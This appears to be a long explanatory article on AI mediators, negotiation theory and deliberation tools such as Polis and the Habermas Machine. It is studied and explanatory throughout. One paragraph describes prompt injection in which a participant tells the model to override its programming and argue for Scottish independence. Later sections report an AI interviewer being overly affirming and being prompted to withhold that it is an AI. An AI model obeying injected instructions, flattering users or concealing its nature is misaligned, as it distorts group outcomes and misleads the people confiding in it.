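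In the agenda's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. A player therefore gets 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so defecting is better even for a player who trusts the other to cooperate. The same was true in the version of the rules example where being the only one to break the rules brought 4. The players may unanimously endorse "we will both cooperate" and still each do better by defecting. Someone who plans to defect has a good reason to endorse the statement, since a defector gets more when the other player cooperates.

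The payoffs are supposed to include everything the players care about. If guilt or lost reputation from breaking their word would lower their payoffs by more than 0.5, they are not really in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A private rating on a seven-point scale probably doesn't have that large an effect, though a public promise might.

Dafoe and colleagues' solution is a conditional commitment. If one player can bind themselves to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Playing repeatedly can have a similar effect. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then never cooperates again. Defecting brings 1.5 once and nothing later, while cooperating brings 1 in every round. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected total as long as the chance of another round is above one third.

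A mediator can help with either solution by drafting suitable terms. The agenda's example of a conditional commitment is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. US states that join it promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have joined. An AI system could suggest a clause like this, or divide a large exchange into small steps so that each side always has something left to lose. But the parties also need a reason to keep their promises, such as a law, a deposit or a reputation, and a mediator can't provide that by drafting terms.

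### Exaggerating to the mediator

Before people can commit to a deal, a mediator has to find one based on what they say they want. Suppose five people disagree about how strict a parking scheme should be, and their true positions on a scale from 0 to 10 are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. A mediator who takes the average would propose 4.2. If the last person claims to want 10, the average rises to 4.8, closer to the 7 they really want. The median, or middle position, stays at 4.

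The person at 7 can move the median only by claiming a position below 4, which would make the result worse for them. Honesty is therefore everyone's best strategy under the median rule, which makes the rule incentive compatible. This holds if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their own position. Dafoe and colleagues count median rules among the "islands of possibility" in a field with several impossibility results.

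If everyone exaggerates under averaging, the mediator also loses information needed to find a better option. The people at 5 and 7 want a higher result, so they claim 10, and the other three claim 0. The average is then 4, and nobody can get a result they like better by changing their claim. This is close to the honest result of 4.2, but the mediator now sees a group split between two extremes, when three of its five members are within a point of 4.

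In most disputes, the options can't be ordered along a single line. The good solution to the fence dispute depended on a patio and a vegetable bed, so choosing a median height would have missed it. When people can rank three or more options in any order, it is much harder to ensure that they rank them honestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule under which every one of those options can win either lets one person decide or sometimes rewards a false ranking. The Schulze method doesn't let one person decide, so the Habermas Machine, which uses it, would be open to strategic voting even if its predictions were perfect.

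Members can also manipulate the system by writing insincere opinions. Someone who would accept a voting age of 17 might call any change outrageous, hoping the reward model will predict that they would rank every moderate draft last. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the system assumes sincere input. They find the effects of strategic behaviour hard to predict, but think some people could learn to manipulate the result through repeated use, without understanding how the system works. They call for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and for research on detecting insincere input and encouraging honesty.

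*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* examines a cruder form of manipulation, *prompt injection*, in which a participant puts instructions to the model, hidden or not, in their text. In an example based on data from a UK deliberation, five people say whether Scotland should leave the UK, and one of them tells the model to override its programming and explain why leaving is beneficial. An attack like this could amplify one view, erase others or push the model's statement off topic. Because it is impossible to test every wording, the study uses taxonomies to explore the main types of attack. It covers only attacks that a human could read.

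Developers can screen opinions for instructions aimed at the model, but exaggeration is harder to catch because a sincere extremist and a bluffing moderate may write the same paragraph. There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 on how much exaggeration alone changes a language model's group statement. The charity study by Parisi and colleagues gives some reason for concern because the AI facilitators often repeated unusual proposals, but nobody had asked the participants to exaggerate. A direct test would assign each participant a position and pay them more the closer the final statement came to it. Some groups would have to report their assigned positions accurately, while others could write whatever they liked.

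### Why some good deals fail

A mediator could instead try to design a negotiation in which both parties do best by being honest. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this requires a sacrifice even in one of the simplest cases, where one seller offers a single item to one possible buyer. Only the seller knows the lowest price worth accepting (the cost), and only the buyer knows the highest price worth paying (the value). The two figures are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range. Both parties know how likely the different figures are. The ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a sale is worthwhile. Both parties care only about their expected gain in money.

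Under these assumptions, no procedure can do all of the following:

- make honesty each party's best strategy when the other is honest;
- leave each party, whatever their figure, expecting to do at least as well as by staying away;
- run without money from outside;
- complete every sale in which the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost.

Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £100. If the cost is £50 and the value is £70, a sale would create a gain of £20. The mediator asks the buyer for an offer and the seller for an asking price and, if the offer is at least as high as the asking price, sets the price halfway between them. The buyer then has a reason to offer less than £70, and the seller has a reason to ask for more than £50. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found a pair of strategies that are best responses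 to each other. The buyer offers two thirds of their value plus £8.33, and the seller asks for two thirds of their cost plus £25. In this example, the buyer offers £55 and the seller asks for £58.33, so the sale fails.

With these strategies, the sale goes through only if the value exceeds the cost by at least £25. This sounds like a clumsy procedure, but Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure that meets the first three conditions has a higher expected gain. To calculate the loss, let £100 equal 1, so that the threshold is 1/4, and let x be the amount by which the value exceeds the cost. Positive values of x have a probability density of 1 − x, because small gaps are more common than large ones. If every worthwhile sale went through, the average gain would be

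∫ x(1 − x) dx from 0 to 1 = 1/6

With the threshold it is

∫ x(1 − x) dx from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

The best feasible procedure therefore captures about 84 percent of the possible gain. It misses about 44 percent of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains.

A mediator with a large budget could avoid the loss. It could charge the buyer the seller's stated cost, £50, and pay the seller the buyer's stated value, £70. Neither could get a better price by lying, because each person's figure affects whether the sale happens but not that person's own price. Every worthwhile sale would go through, but in this example the mediator would have to pay £20, which is the entire gain from the sale.

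### What a more capable mediator could change

The theorem applies to any procedure that fits its assumptions, including a long conversation with a very perceptive mediator. Better reasoning doesn't remove the parties' incentive to hide what they know. Human mediators face the same limit, so an AI system that fails to close some worthwhile deals doesn't necessarily lack cooperative intelligence.

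To give the parties a reason to be honest, the best procedure requires the mediator to refuse a sale when they truthfully report figures £20 apart, even though it knows that both could gain. If it allowed the sale, future parties would expect this and start shading their figures again. The mediator therefore has its own commitment problem. A language model trained to produce agreements that people approve of could be particularly bad at walking away. The "trustworthy mediator" of the 2020 agenda would need to keep secrets and sometimes refuse to broker a deal.

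A more capable mediator could do better by changing the situation so the assumptions no longer hold. If it could verify the seller's cost from business records, it could set the price just above that cost, and the buyer would accept almost every time a sale was worthwhile. The seller would gain very little and might refuse to share the records, so the mediator would have to offer the seller a larger share of the gain.

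The AI could also look for new terms. Suppose an early delivery date or a repair contract would make the item worth at least £110 to any buyer, without raising any seller's cost above £100. Both sides would then accept £105 in every case, without needing to reveal their values or costs. Finding an option that nobody had stated would be most valuable in cases like this. People may also be more honest than the theory assumes, which experiments on real bargaining could test.

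However, the theorem assumes that both sides will carry out any sale they agree to. If the buyer can take the item and keep the money, the two sides again face something like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A slate of statements with a guarantee

Some groups want an accurate picture of what their members think rather than a deal, and here theory has a more encouraging result. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to turn many written opinions into a *slate*, a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the participants.

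The method uses two kinds of query to a language model. In a *discriminative query*, the model estimates how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, as the Habermas Machine's reward model does. In a *generative query*, the model writes a new statement for a set of people. The query specifies a number r, and the model should return the statement whose r-th highest rating in the set is as high as possible. If r is 1, the statement may suit one person perfectly and nobody else, and if r equals the size of the set, the result is a lowest common denominator.

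For 100 people and five statements, the procedure first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is greatest. It adds that statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats this with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement after five rounds.

Fish and colleagues prove that the slate has a property they call *balanced justified representation*. If 20 or more people would all say that a statement missing from the slate captures their view "excellently" or better, then at least one of them must rate a statement on the slate that highly. The same holds for every other rating level.

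The proof starts with the first person in this group whom the procedure set aside. The whole group was still available until then, so the generative query could have returned the missing statement. The statement it returned instead must have had at least 20 ratings just as high, including this person's. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including those no participant thought of, but it is fairly modest, because one well-represented person in a group of 20 is enough to satisfy it.

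The proof assumes that the model answers every query perfectly. It also assumes that the model can read everyone's opinions at once, which may be impossible in a large population. Fish and colleagues show that queries on small subsets of people can't guarantee representation in general. But if people's preferences have enough structure, random samples are very likely to be enough, and they don't have to grow with the population.

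To see how far a real model falls short, the team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on survey data about abortion policy. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. It had a lot of information about each participant, who had written between 124 and 1,324 words and rated several example statements. The generative query was harder because GPT-4o struggled to identify people who might agree with one another. The team therefore used separate software to form like-minded groups and had the model write a statement for each group.

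### The abortion pilot

The survey was part of an August 2024 pilot reported in the current version of the 2023 paper. One sample of 100 US residents supplied the opinions, and a new sample of 100 rated the resulting slate of five statements. Three statements clearly supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. The team then assigned 20 of the raters to each statement to maximize the average rating. For comparison, it did the same with a slate that GPT-4o wrote from all the opinions in response to a single prompt.

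| Result for 100 raters | Full procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Felt represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Felt represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest neglected group found | 5 | 9 |

A "neglected group" is a set of people who would all rate some statement from the other slate higher than any of them rated their own. Violating the guarantee takes a group of at least 20, and the team found no group that large for either slate. But the team could check each slate only against the five statements on the other, while the guarantee covers all possible statements.

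The single prompt reached 78 percent, only six people short of the 84 percent, and that difference could be chance. Most of the success probably came from offering five statements instead of one and from GPT-4o's ability to summarize. The guarantee adds a clear standard that people can check. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest using it this way by having participants vote on each other's statements as well as the slate. Participants would reject the slate if the votes on any participant's statement revealed a neglected group. This would catch many of the model's mistakes without anyone trusting its predictions, though it would still depend on honest votes.

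### When the model makes mistakes

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a successor paper also called *Generative Social Choice*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives when the model makes mistakes. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. Their result uses four measures of error:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- δ is how far the generated statement may fall short of the rating level that the query asked for.
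- γ is the support it finds, as a fraction of the most that any statement could get.
- μ is the fraction of the word limit that the model effectively uses, since GPT-4o often writes less than it may.

The guarantee then covers only groups that are larger than their fair size by a factor of 1/(γμ). It also allows a group's members to rate a missing statement up to 2β + δ levels higher than the ones they got.

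If β and δ are both 1 and γ and μ are both 0.8, a group that should need 20 members for a statement needs 32. Even then, its members could all get statements that they rate three levels below the one they wanted. On a scale with six or seven levels, little of the guarantee is left. Because β is the largest error, not the average, the 0.93 in the pilot doesn't show that a real model would do even this well. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can offer better protection against errors in the ratings. But these are worst cases, and in their simulations the slates came much closer to full representation.

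They also built a working version with GPT-4o and tried it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. It had higher average ratings than four simpler methods on all four sets, but the ratings came from GPT-4o with a different prompt, not from people. On reviews of an obesity drug, GPT-4o scored 3.15 out of 6 when given the topic but no reviews. The full procedure scored 3.39, but the difference was not quite statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the procedure does better than guessing from the topic alone.

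Neither version of the method makes honesty the best strategy, and both papers list prompt injection as an unsolved risk.

### One text or several

A consensus text has to suit everyone, which may be impossible on a subject like abortion. In the pilot, people gave the ten statements from both slates an average rating of only 2.74, between "moderately" and "well", but gave the statements they were matched with an average of over 5. This suggests that a single text would have to leave out much of what people cared about, though it isn't a fair test of a consensus text because none of the ten statements was meant to please everyone.

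A slate can also show how common each view is. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of ten people, nine who hold one view and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would misrepresent this group. Their rule gives the majority view nine tenths of the words. A single statement can also give the minority its share, as the Habermas Machine's statements roughly do, but a reader can't easily tell from a blended text who disagrees with whom.

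The slate doesn't resolve the disagreement, though. If the two hunters receive one statement in favour of stag and another in favour of hare, they still don't know which to hunt. To coordinate, they need a single text that both endorse, and players in a Prisoner's Dilemma need enforcement as well. A mediator could use a slate to learn what different people want, then look for a trade between them before drafting an agreement.

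This order creates its own incentive to exaggerate. Someone who only wants a slate to represent them has little reason to do so, because it could leave them with a statement more extreme than their own view. But people who know that a negotiation will follow have a strong incentive to treat the slate as their opening bid.

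## Experiments with AI in negotiation and dispute resolution

To find a good trade, a mediator has to learn how much each party cares about each issue, and the parties' demands usually don't show this. Suppose a supplier and a shop are arguing about an order. The supplier wants payment in advance and four weeks to deliver, while the shop wants delivery within a week and 60 days to pay. For the supplier, getting its way is worth 8 points on payment and 2 on delivery, and for the shop these values are reversed. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets half of 8 plus half of 2, or 5 points. If the shop pays in advance and the supplier delivers within a week, each gets 8.

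Even an accurate summary of the demands would show only two disagreements, and the obvious compromise would be to split the difference on both. A better deal would have each party give way on the issue it cares less about, which negotiation researchers call *logrolling*, but finding that deal requires knowing both parties' priorities. Each party also has a reason to hide its priorities. If the supplier found out that the shop hardly cares when it pays, the supplier could demand payment in advance and still insist on meeting halfway on delivery. The supplier would then get 9 points and the shop 4.

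An AI system that found such trades would do more than summarize. The best evidence would come from studies that measure how often people reach a deal, how much they gain in total, how they divide the gain and whether they keep to the terms. Many studies measure only whether people like what the AI wrote.

### Judging messages on paper

*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) described an early prototype of a chat platform for small legal disputes. GPT-4 could reword angry messages, draft messages for a human mediator or, experimentally, join the conversation itself. In one example, it turned a threat to go to court over a water leak into a polite hope of finding a solution before considering legal action. The other side would probably take the new wording better, but it contains no new offer. The evaluation used examples like this one and involved no real disputants.

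Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) later ran a blind comparison of human and GPT-4o interventions in *Robots in the Middle*. They wrote 50 short disputes of four messages each, about matters such as parcel deliveries and noise. For each dispute, a person and GPT-4o separately chose up to three types of intervention, such as suggesting a break, from a list of 13 published by Canada's Department of Justice. Each then wrote a message to the parties using the types the person had chosen.

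Raters judged GPT-4o's choice of intervention better than the person's in 22 of the 50 disputes, worse in 19 and equally good in nine. GPT-4o had a larger advantage in the messages, where raters judged its version better in 30 disputes, worse in eight and equally good in 12. However, the human writers were co-authors of the paper. None of the writers or raters had training in mediation or spoke English as a first language, so GPT-4o's fluency may have strongly influenced the ratings.

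The human messages also got lower ratings for proposing very specific solutions. A mediator who imposes a solution is overstepping, but such ratings could also penalize a specific proposal that would have settled the dispute, such as "pay in advance and get the goods within a week."

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 106 people compare mediation messages for recorded disputes, and 71 preferred GPT-4's message to one from a novice human. Without seeing how the disputes ended, GPT-4 also rated the need to intervene higher in disputes that the parties failed to settle (5.5 out of 10 on average) than in those they settled (3.2). But the disputes were already over, so the parties could not respond to GPT-4's messages.

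### A live dispute over a jersey

Hale and Gratch, whose AI mediator calmed people down better than novice humans did, ran an experiment closer to real mediation. They had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer believed the seller had sent the wrong one, the seller believed the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. The two sides had to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies. Sellers first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered to them. They were paid $3.50, plus a bonus of up to $3 for getting what they had said they wanted. They got no bonus if either side walked away.

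Some disputes leave more room for trades than others. Hale and Gratch measured this as *integrative potential*, which compares the two sides' lists of points, a and b:

IP = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

a · b means multiplying the two sides' points for each issue and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared points. The result is 0 if the parties have the same priorities and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. The supplier and the shop would score 1 − 32/68, or about 0.53. A seller with the average priorities in this experiment would score about 0.08, largely because the refund mattered most to both sides.

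The chat then had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. In the AI version, a small GPT-5 model read each new message and scored the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the score was above 7, a larger GPT-5 model wrote to the parties.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Novice human | 50 | 58% |

The AI group had the fewest failures, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The result is compatible with anything from 25 percentage points fewer failures than with no mediator to 11 points more. Reliably detecting a true difference of seven points would take roughly 800 disputes in each group.

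The AI's advantage over human mediators in joint gains seemed to grow with integrative potential, though the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). This analysis left out the group without a mediator, so it can't show that AI mediation is better than none. Hale and Gratch also counted a failed negotiation as zero points, so the pattern could come from negotiators reaching agreement more often rather than reaching better agreements.

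The AI and human mediators differed most clearly in what they wrote. The AI suggested a trade at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, and the humans at 7 percent. In one dispute, the AI proposed that the buyer apologize and the seller change or remove the review and give a 20 percent store credit. The store credit went beyond the four listed issues, though it is a familiar idea. One human mediator just told the parties that they would both have to make some compromises.

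The summarization hypothesis doesn't predict this. However, Hale and Gratch gave every mediator both sides' points in advance, so the AI didn't have to learn each side's priorities, which is the hard part of the supplier's dispute.

GPT-4o also played every buyer. In earlier research where people played both sides of the same scenario, about one dispute in five ended without a settlement. With GPT-4o as the buyer and no mediator, more than half did. The settlement rates are therefore a poor guide to what would happen between two people, though the high failure rate isn't itself a flaw, because Hale and Gratch wanted disputes difficult enough to need a mediator.

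Hale and Kim's team studied 98 disputes between two people, each mediated by a human novice. The team reports that the parties did better when their mediator behaved more as GPT-4o would have. But calm disputes could explain both the similarity and the better outcomes, because they are easier to resolve and give both a model and a person little reason to step in.

### Finding out what a party wants

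Human mediators often skip private talks with the parties before a joint session. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34 percent held no such substantive talks in civil cases and 61 percent held none in family cases.

Bergen and Kraus had 38 students prepare for a dispute between three roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked for 8 to 10 minutes to a system built on GPT-4o, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. A separate part of the system, which only made predictions, estimated each student's preferences with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the mediators. This is direct evidence that a language model can learn people's priorities by asking about them, though the sample was small and the students had little reason to hide anything.

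The system was also too agreeable. About 37 percent of its messages contained affirming content, compared with 19 percent of the mediators' messages. Students who had used it rated the issues as slightly more important afterwards (by 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important (by 0.36). In the supplier's dispute, this kind of entrenchment could eliminate the gain from trading concessions. If the private talks led both parties to value payment and delivery equally, at 5 points each, a trade would give each party 5 points, the same as meeting halfway.

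Bergen and Kraus then rewrote the prompts so the system would challenge vague answers and ask how realistic a plan was. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 17 percent, but trust in the mediator no longer rose by a statistically significant amount. The results for this version don't include the importance ratings, so it isn't clear whether students became more flexible.

The other two roommates were fictional and the students never negotiated with anyone, so the evidence of benefit is the students' own reports of trust and confidence. Hale and Gratch's mediator had both sides' priorities without asking for them, and Bergen and Kraus's system interviewed only one party. Nobody seems to have had an AI interview both parties in private and then broker a deal between them. Bergen and Kraus plan to interview all the parties to a dispute, but would leave the joint session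 to a human mediator.

### Negotiations between models

Some researchers avoid the cost of recruiting people by having models play the parties. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six multi-party, multi-issue cases from Harvard Law School's negotiation training materials. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played every party. The mediator was a model with either a simple prompt or a longer "social" one, which had it look for problems such as anger or biased reasoning before choosing a strategy. Each entry in the table is the average rise in consensus, in percentage points, over 30 conversations.

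| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple prompt | Social prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator raised consensus by about four points both when the parties were competing, the closest case to a hostile dispute, and when they were already accommodating. It seems to have hindered them when they preferred to put off difficult topics.

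The consensus score is a weak measure of a good deal, because a mediator that talked a weaker party into giving up would score well. GPT-4.1 rated how much the parties agreed based on what they wrote, and partly on their tone. Every party started with a ranked list of options, so Liu and colleagues could have checked how well the outcome served each of them, but the main measures don't include this.

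GPT-4.1 also rated how well each intervention dealt with the problems in the conversation. Liu and colleagues' most useful result is that these ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much the intervention improved the trend in consensus. They suggest that stubborn parties reject good advice, and that a good mediator may have to bring disagreements into the open first. The trend is also a noisy measure, because it covers only five turns on either side of an intervention. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the messages people rated highly in the earlier studies would have resolved any disputes.

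*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes AgentMediation, a similar simulation for legal disputes. People with a legal qualification evaluated the realism of the simulated mediations. They can judge whether a transcript is plausible, but not how the particular people in a dispute would have reacted.

### Help for one side

An AI coach works for one party, so it falls under what the 2020 agenda calls the individual perspective. In a test reported in *ACE* (2024), buyers who had received feedback from an AI coach agreed on an average price of $12,485 in their next negotiation, compared with $13,091 for those without it. The coached buyers had already done $233 better in the first negotiation, before any coaching, so the coach's effect is probably closer to $370 than to $600. Sellers lose whatever buyers gain from the lower price, so if the sellers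 had a coach as well, the two effects might cancel out.

AI coaching isn't necessarily better preparation for a negotiation than a book. Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, compared their own AI coach with ChatGPT and a traditional handbook in an experiment with 267 people. Participants valued the chance to rehearse with AI, but often found its guidance wordy and fragmented. The study measured how prepared people were, but not the results of their later negotiations. *Not My Truce* (2026) examines whether the benefits of coaching depend on personality, but it also focuses on how useful people find the coach and how they engage with it, rather than on negotiation results.

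AI help for one negotiator can benefit everyone if there is more to negotiate than a price. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Players held coloured chips, and each colour was worth a different, private amount to each player. They took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones. Each group played three games, and the same Google model helped in a different way in each. As an advisor it suggested a move, as a coach it commented on the player's own idea, and as a delegate it made the move itself. Players could always ignore the AI and act alone.

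Only the delegate significantly raised the group's total gain, although 44 percent of players preferred the advisor and 19 percent the delegate. With all three kinds of help, the model's proposals created more joint gain than people's own proposals. But players with the advisor or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to the kinds of trades people usually make. Players who weren't using the AI also gained 21.6 percent more when others used delegates, because they received better offers.

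This is the strongest evidence from human participants that AI can increase joint gains. A chip trade can leave both sides better off, whereas a lower price helps only the buyer. That probably explains why the delegate helped other players while the ACE coach cost the sellers money. But nobody in the chip game had a grievance, and the players exchanged offers without discussion. The delegate also acted for one player at a time, so it wasn't a mediator.

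Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered a randomized experiment that may provide evidence from real purchases. It studies AI-assisted bargaining with buyers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace.

### Tools for humanitarian negotiators

Aid organizations negotiate with armed groups and governments to reach people in conflict zones. In interviews for *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), 13 experienced negotiators said they wanted help analysing cases and coming up with ideas, but worried about confidentiality and bias in the models. The researchers also tested ChatGPT, but only for preparing negotiations. They built ChatGPT versions of three standard planning tools, tried them on two real cases, and checked whether the results were good and stable.

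*ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2024) reports that a veteran negotiator on the research team and some peers had found uses for ChatGPT without waiting for purpose-built tools, though they worried that it could do harm. The study focuses on helping negotiators understand the context of a case. Like a coach, such a tool serves one side. That may well be right when that side is trying to get food to civilians, but people still have to find a deal themselves.

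The Cooperative AI Foundation is funding a more ambitious project at Harvard, led by Finale Doshi-Velez, with $213,707 for 2024 to 2027. Doshi-Velez also co-wrote one of the 2020 calls for research on AI and cooperation. Her project builds on coalition-building games, in which players decide whom to join forces with. Software agents will learn by trial and error how to form coalitions that serve several goals over repeated rounds, while language models extract important facts from case files. She plans to test the method with lay people in invented scenarios and with teams of frontline negotiators. The tests with negotiators would provide evidence from practitioners, which research on AI mediators mostly lacks.

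### Confidences and neutrality

A party will reveal its priorities to a mediator only if it expects the mediator to protect them. A mediator can give priorities away without repeating them. Suppose the shop confides that it could easily pay in advance, and the mediator then proposes advance payment in exchange for fast delivery. The supplier can guess from the proposal that the shop doesn't mind paying early, and may start pressing for 9 points instead of 8. A mediator can limit the damage by proposing several packages at once, which makes it harder to tell which one is based on something a party said in confidence.

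A language model given both sides' private information may also reveal it by accident. One AI message in the jersey experiment stated that the buyer wanted "a full or partial refund". If the buyer hadn't already written this in the chat, the message revealed to the seller that a partial refund might be enough. Hale and Gratch don't report checking for such leaks.

Bergen and Kraus avoid the problem by having their system talk to only one party, but it then writes a report for the human mediator, who must decide what to disclose. They also prompt the system not to say it is an AI when it introduces itself, although it must admit this if asked. Someone deciding what to confide would want to know from the start that they are talking to an AI, and who can read the transcript.

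One remedy is to let people approve what the other side sees. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), a study of 12 students and a scripted disagreement, recommends letting participants control how their private reflections become public. *ASIDE* (2026) describes a system with a similar step. Ten couples revisited a real argument they had had by text more than a week earlier. Each partner separately edited the AI's guesses about what had been going on in their minds, and then the couple looked at both versions together. The study explored what couples learned about each other, but didn't test whether they settled anything.

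A mediator can also favour whoever runs it. Hale and colleagues instructed the human mediators who wrote messages for recorded disputes to imagine working for an online retailer. A real retailer might prefer the settlement that costs it least, and a model trained on its past settlements could learn that preference while still sounding neutral.

The total gain alone wouldn't reveal this. In the supplier's dispute, the lopsided deal totals 13 (9 and 4), compared with 10 for meeting halfway. A tool built to maximize joint gains would score it as an improvement, even though the shop loses a point. Researchers therefore need to report what each side gets and compare it with what that side would have got without the AI.

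### Keeping to the deal

None of these experiments tested whether people keep their agreements. The jersey didn't exist, so no seller had to send a refund, and the trades in the chip game took effect as soon as the players accepted them.

Online platforms for consumer disputes would be a good place to test AI mediators, because both sides would be real people with their own money at stake. There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI has mediated a dispute under those conditions. Westermann and colleagues cite a platform that works with Quebec's consumer protection authority, where 70 percent of cases settle, 45 percent through negotiation between the parties and 25 percent through mediation. Such a platform could randomly assign cases to an AI or a human mediator, then check two months later whether the promised refunds had arrived. The aim shouldn't be to settle every case,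 since some failures are unavoidable when only the parties know their own limits.

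## AI-assisted deliberation in public use

Nobody in the negotiation experiments had to carry out a deal. Governments and peace groups have used AI on real plans and conflicts, where an agreement could lead to action. Judging these cases requires knowing who took part, what the AI did, what people agreed on and what anyone then did about it. Organizers tend to publish plenty about the turnout and the agreement, but the AI's contribution and the consequences are harder to find out about.

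### How Polis finds agreement

Polis, the platform that Dafoe and colleagues cited in 2020, has one of the longest records of public use. An organizer asks an open question, and participants answer in short statements. Other participants see these one at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to a statement, but they can add their own.

The software keeps the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It compresses this table into a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides them into a few opinion groups. It then looks for statements with support in every group. If A members of a group agree with a statement, out of V who voted on it, the software estimates the group's support as

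P = (A + 1) / (V + 2)

The added numbers stop a statement with a single favourable vote from scoring 100 percent. Multiplying the estimates for all the groups gives a score called *group-informed consensus*. Suppose a town has one opinion group of 900 people and another of 100, and everyone votes on two proposals.

| Proposal | Agree in the larger group | Agree in the smaller group | Agree overall | Score |
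|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the high street to cars | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.10 |
| Widen the pavements | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The road closure ranks first by a simple count, but the pavements rank well ahead by the consensus score. A minority that votes together, however small, can therefore stop a proposal from ranking first.

Polis in this form doesn't write anything, so it can't produce an option that nobody stated. It can show that an option someone stated has support on both sides, which the participants might not have noticed. The score also favours statements that people can support without giving anything up, such as "the town should be a pleasant place to live", so support across groups isn't evidence that anyone has compromised.

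### Taiwan and Finland

The best-known use of Polis began in Taiwan in 2014, when civic-minded programmers set up vTaiwan, a consultation process run with the government. In 2015 vTaiwan took up the dispute over Uber. Participants divided into supporters and opponents of the company, but both groups agreed that the government should push taxi firms to match Uber's quality of service. The organizers presented the points of agreement to officials, Uber and taxi representatives at a public meeting, and in 2016 the government issued new rules for app-based taxis.

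In this case an agreement did lead to regulation, but the software only sorted votes. A participant wrote the proposal, people argued over the terms, and officials turned the result into rules. The results never bound the government, but vTaiwan's organizers reported in 2018 that more than 80 percent of 26 issues had led to government action. However, "action" can mean many things, and officials had shown interest in these issues by taking part.

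A national consultation in Finland shows that the method works for larger numbers. More than 18,000 people took part in "What do you think, Finland?" in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Finland's Sitra fund ran the consultation on a version of Polis adapted to Finnish. The consultation produced a map of public opinion rather than an agreement, and the brief doesn't link it to any decision.

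### A million votes in Bowling Green

Bowling Green, Kentucky, combined Polis with a language model. The city is in Warren County, which had around 150,000 people at the end of 2025 and may have 233,000 by 2050. In early 2025 the county worked with InnoEngine, a local consultancy, and Jigsaw, Google's technology incubator, to ask people what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. Anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could take part, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*.

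Over 33 days, 7,890 people contributed 3,940 ideas and gave 1,034,868 responses, according to Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*. If nearly all of these responses were votes, the average participant voted on about 130 ideas, and Polis had to place people on its map with about 97 percent of the possible votes missing.

Jigsaw's Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini models, then helped turn the ideas and votes into a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* estimates that this saved 28 days of work.

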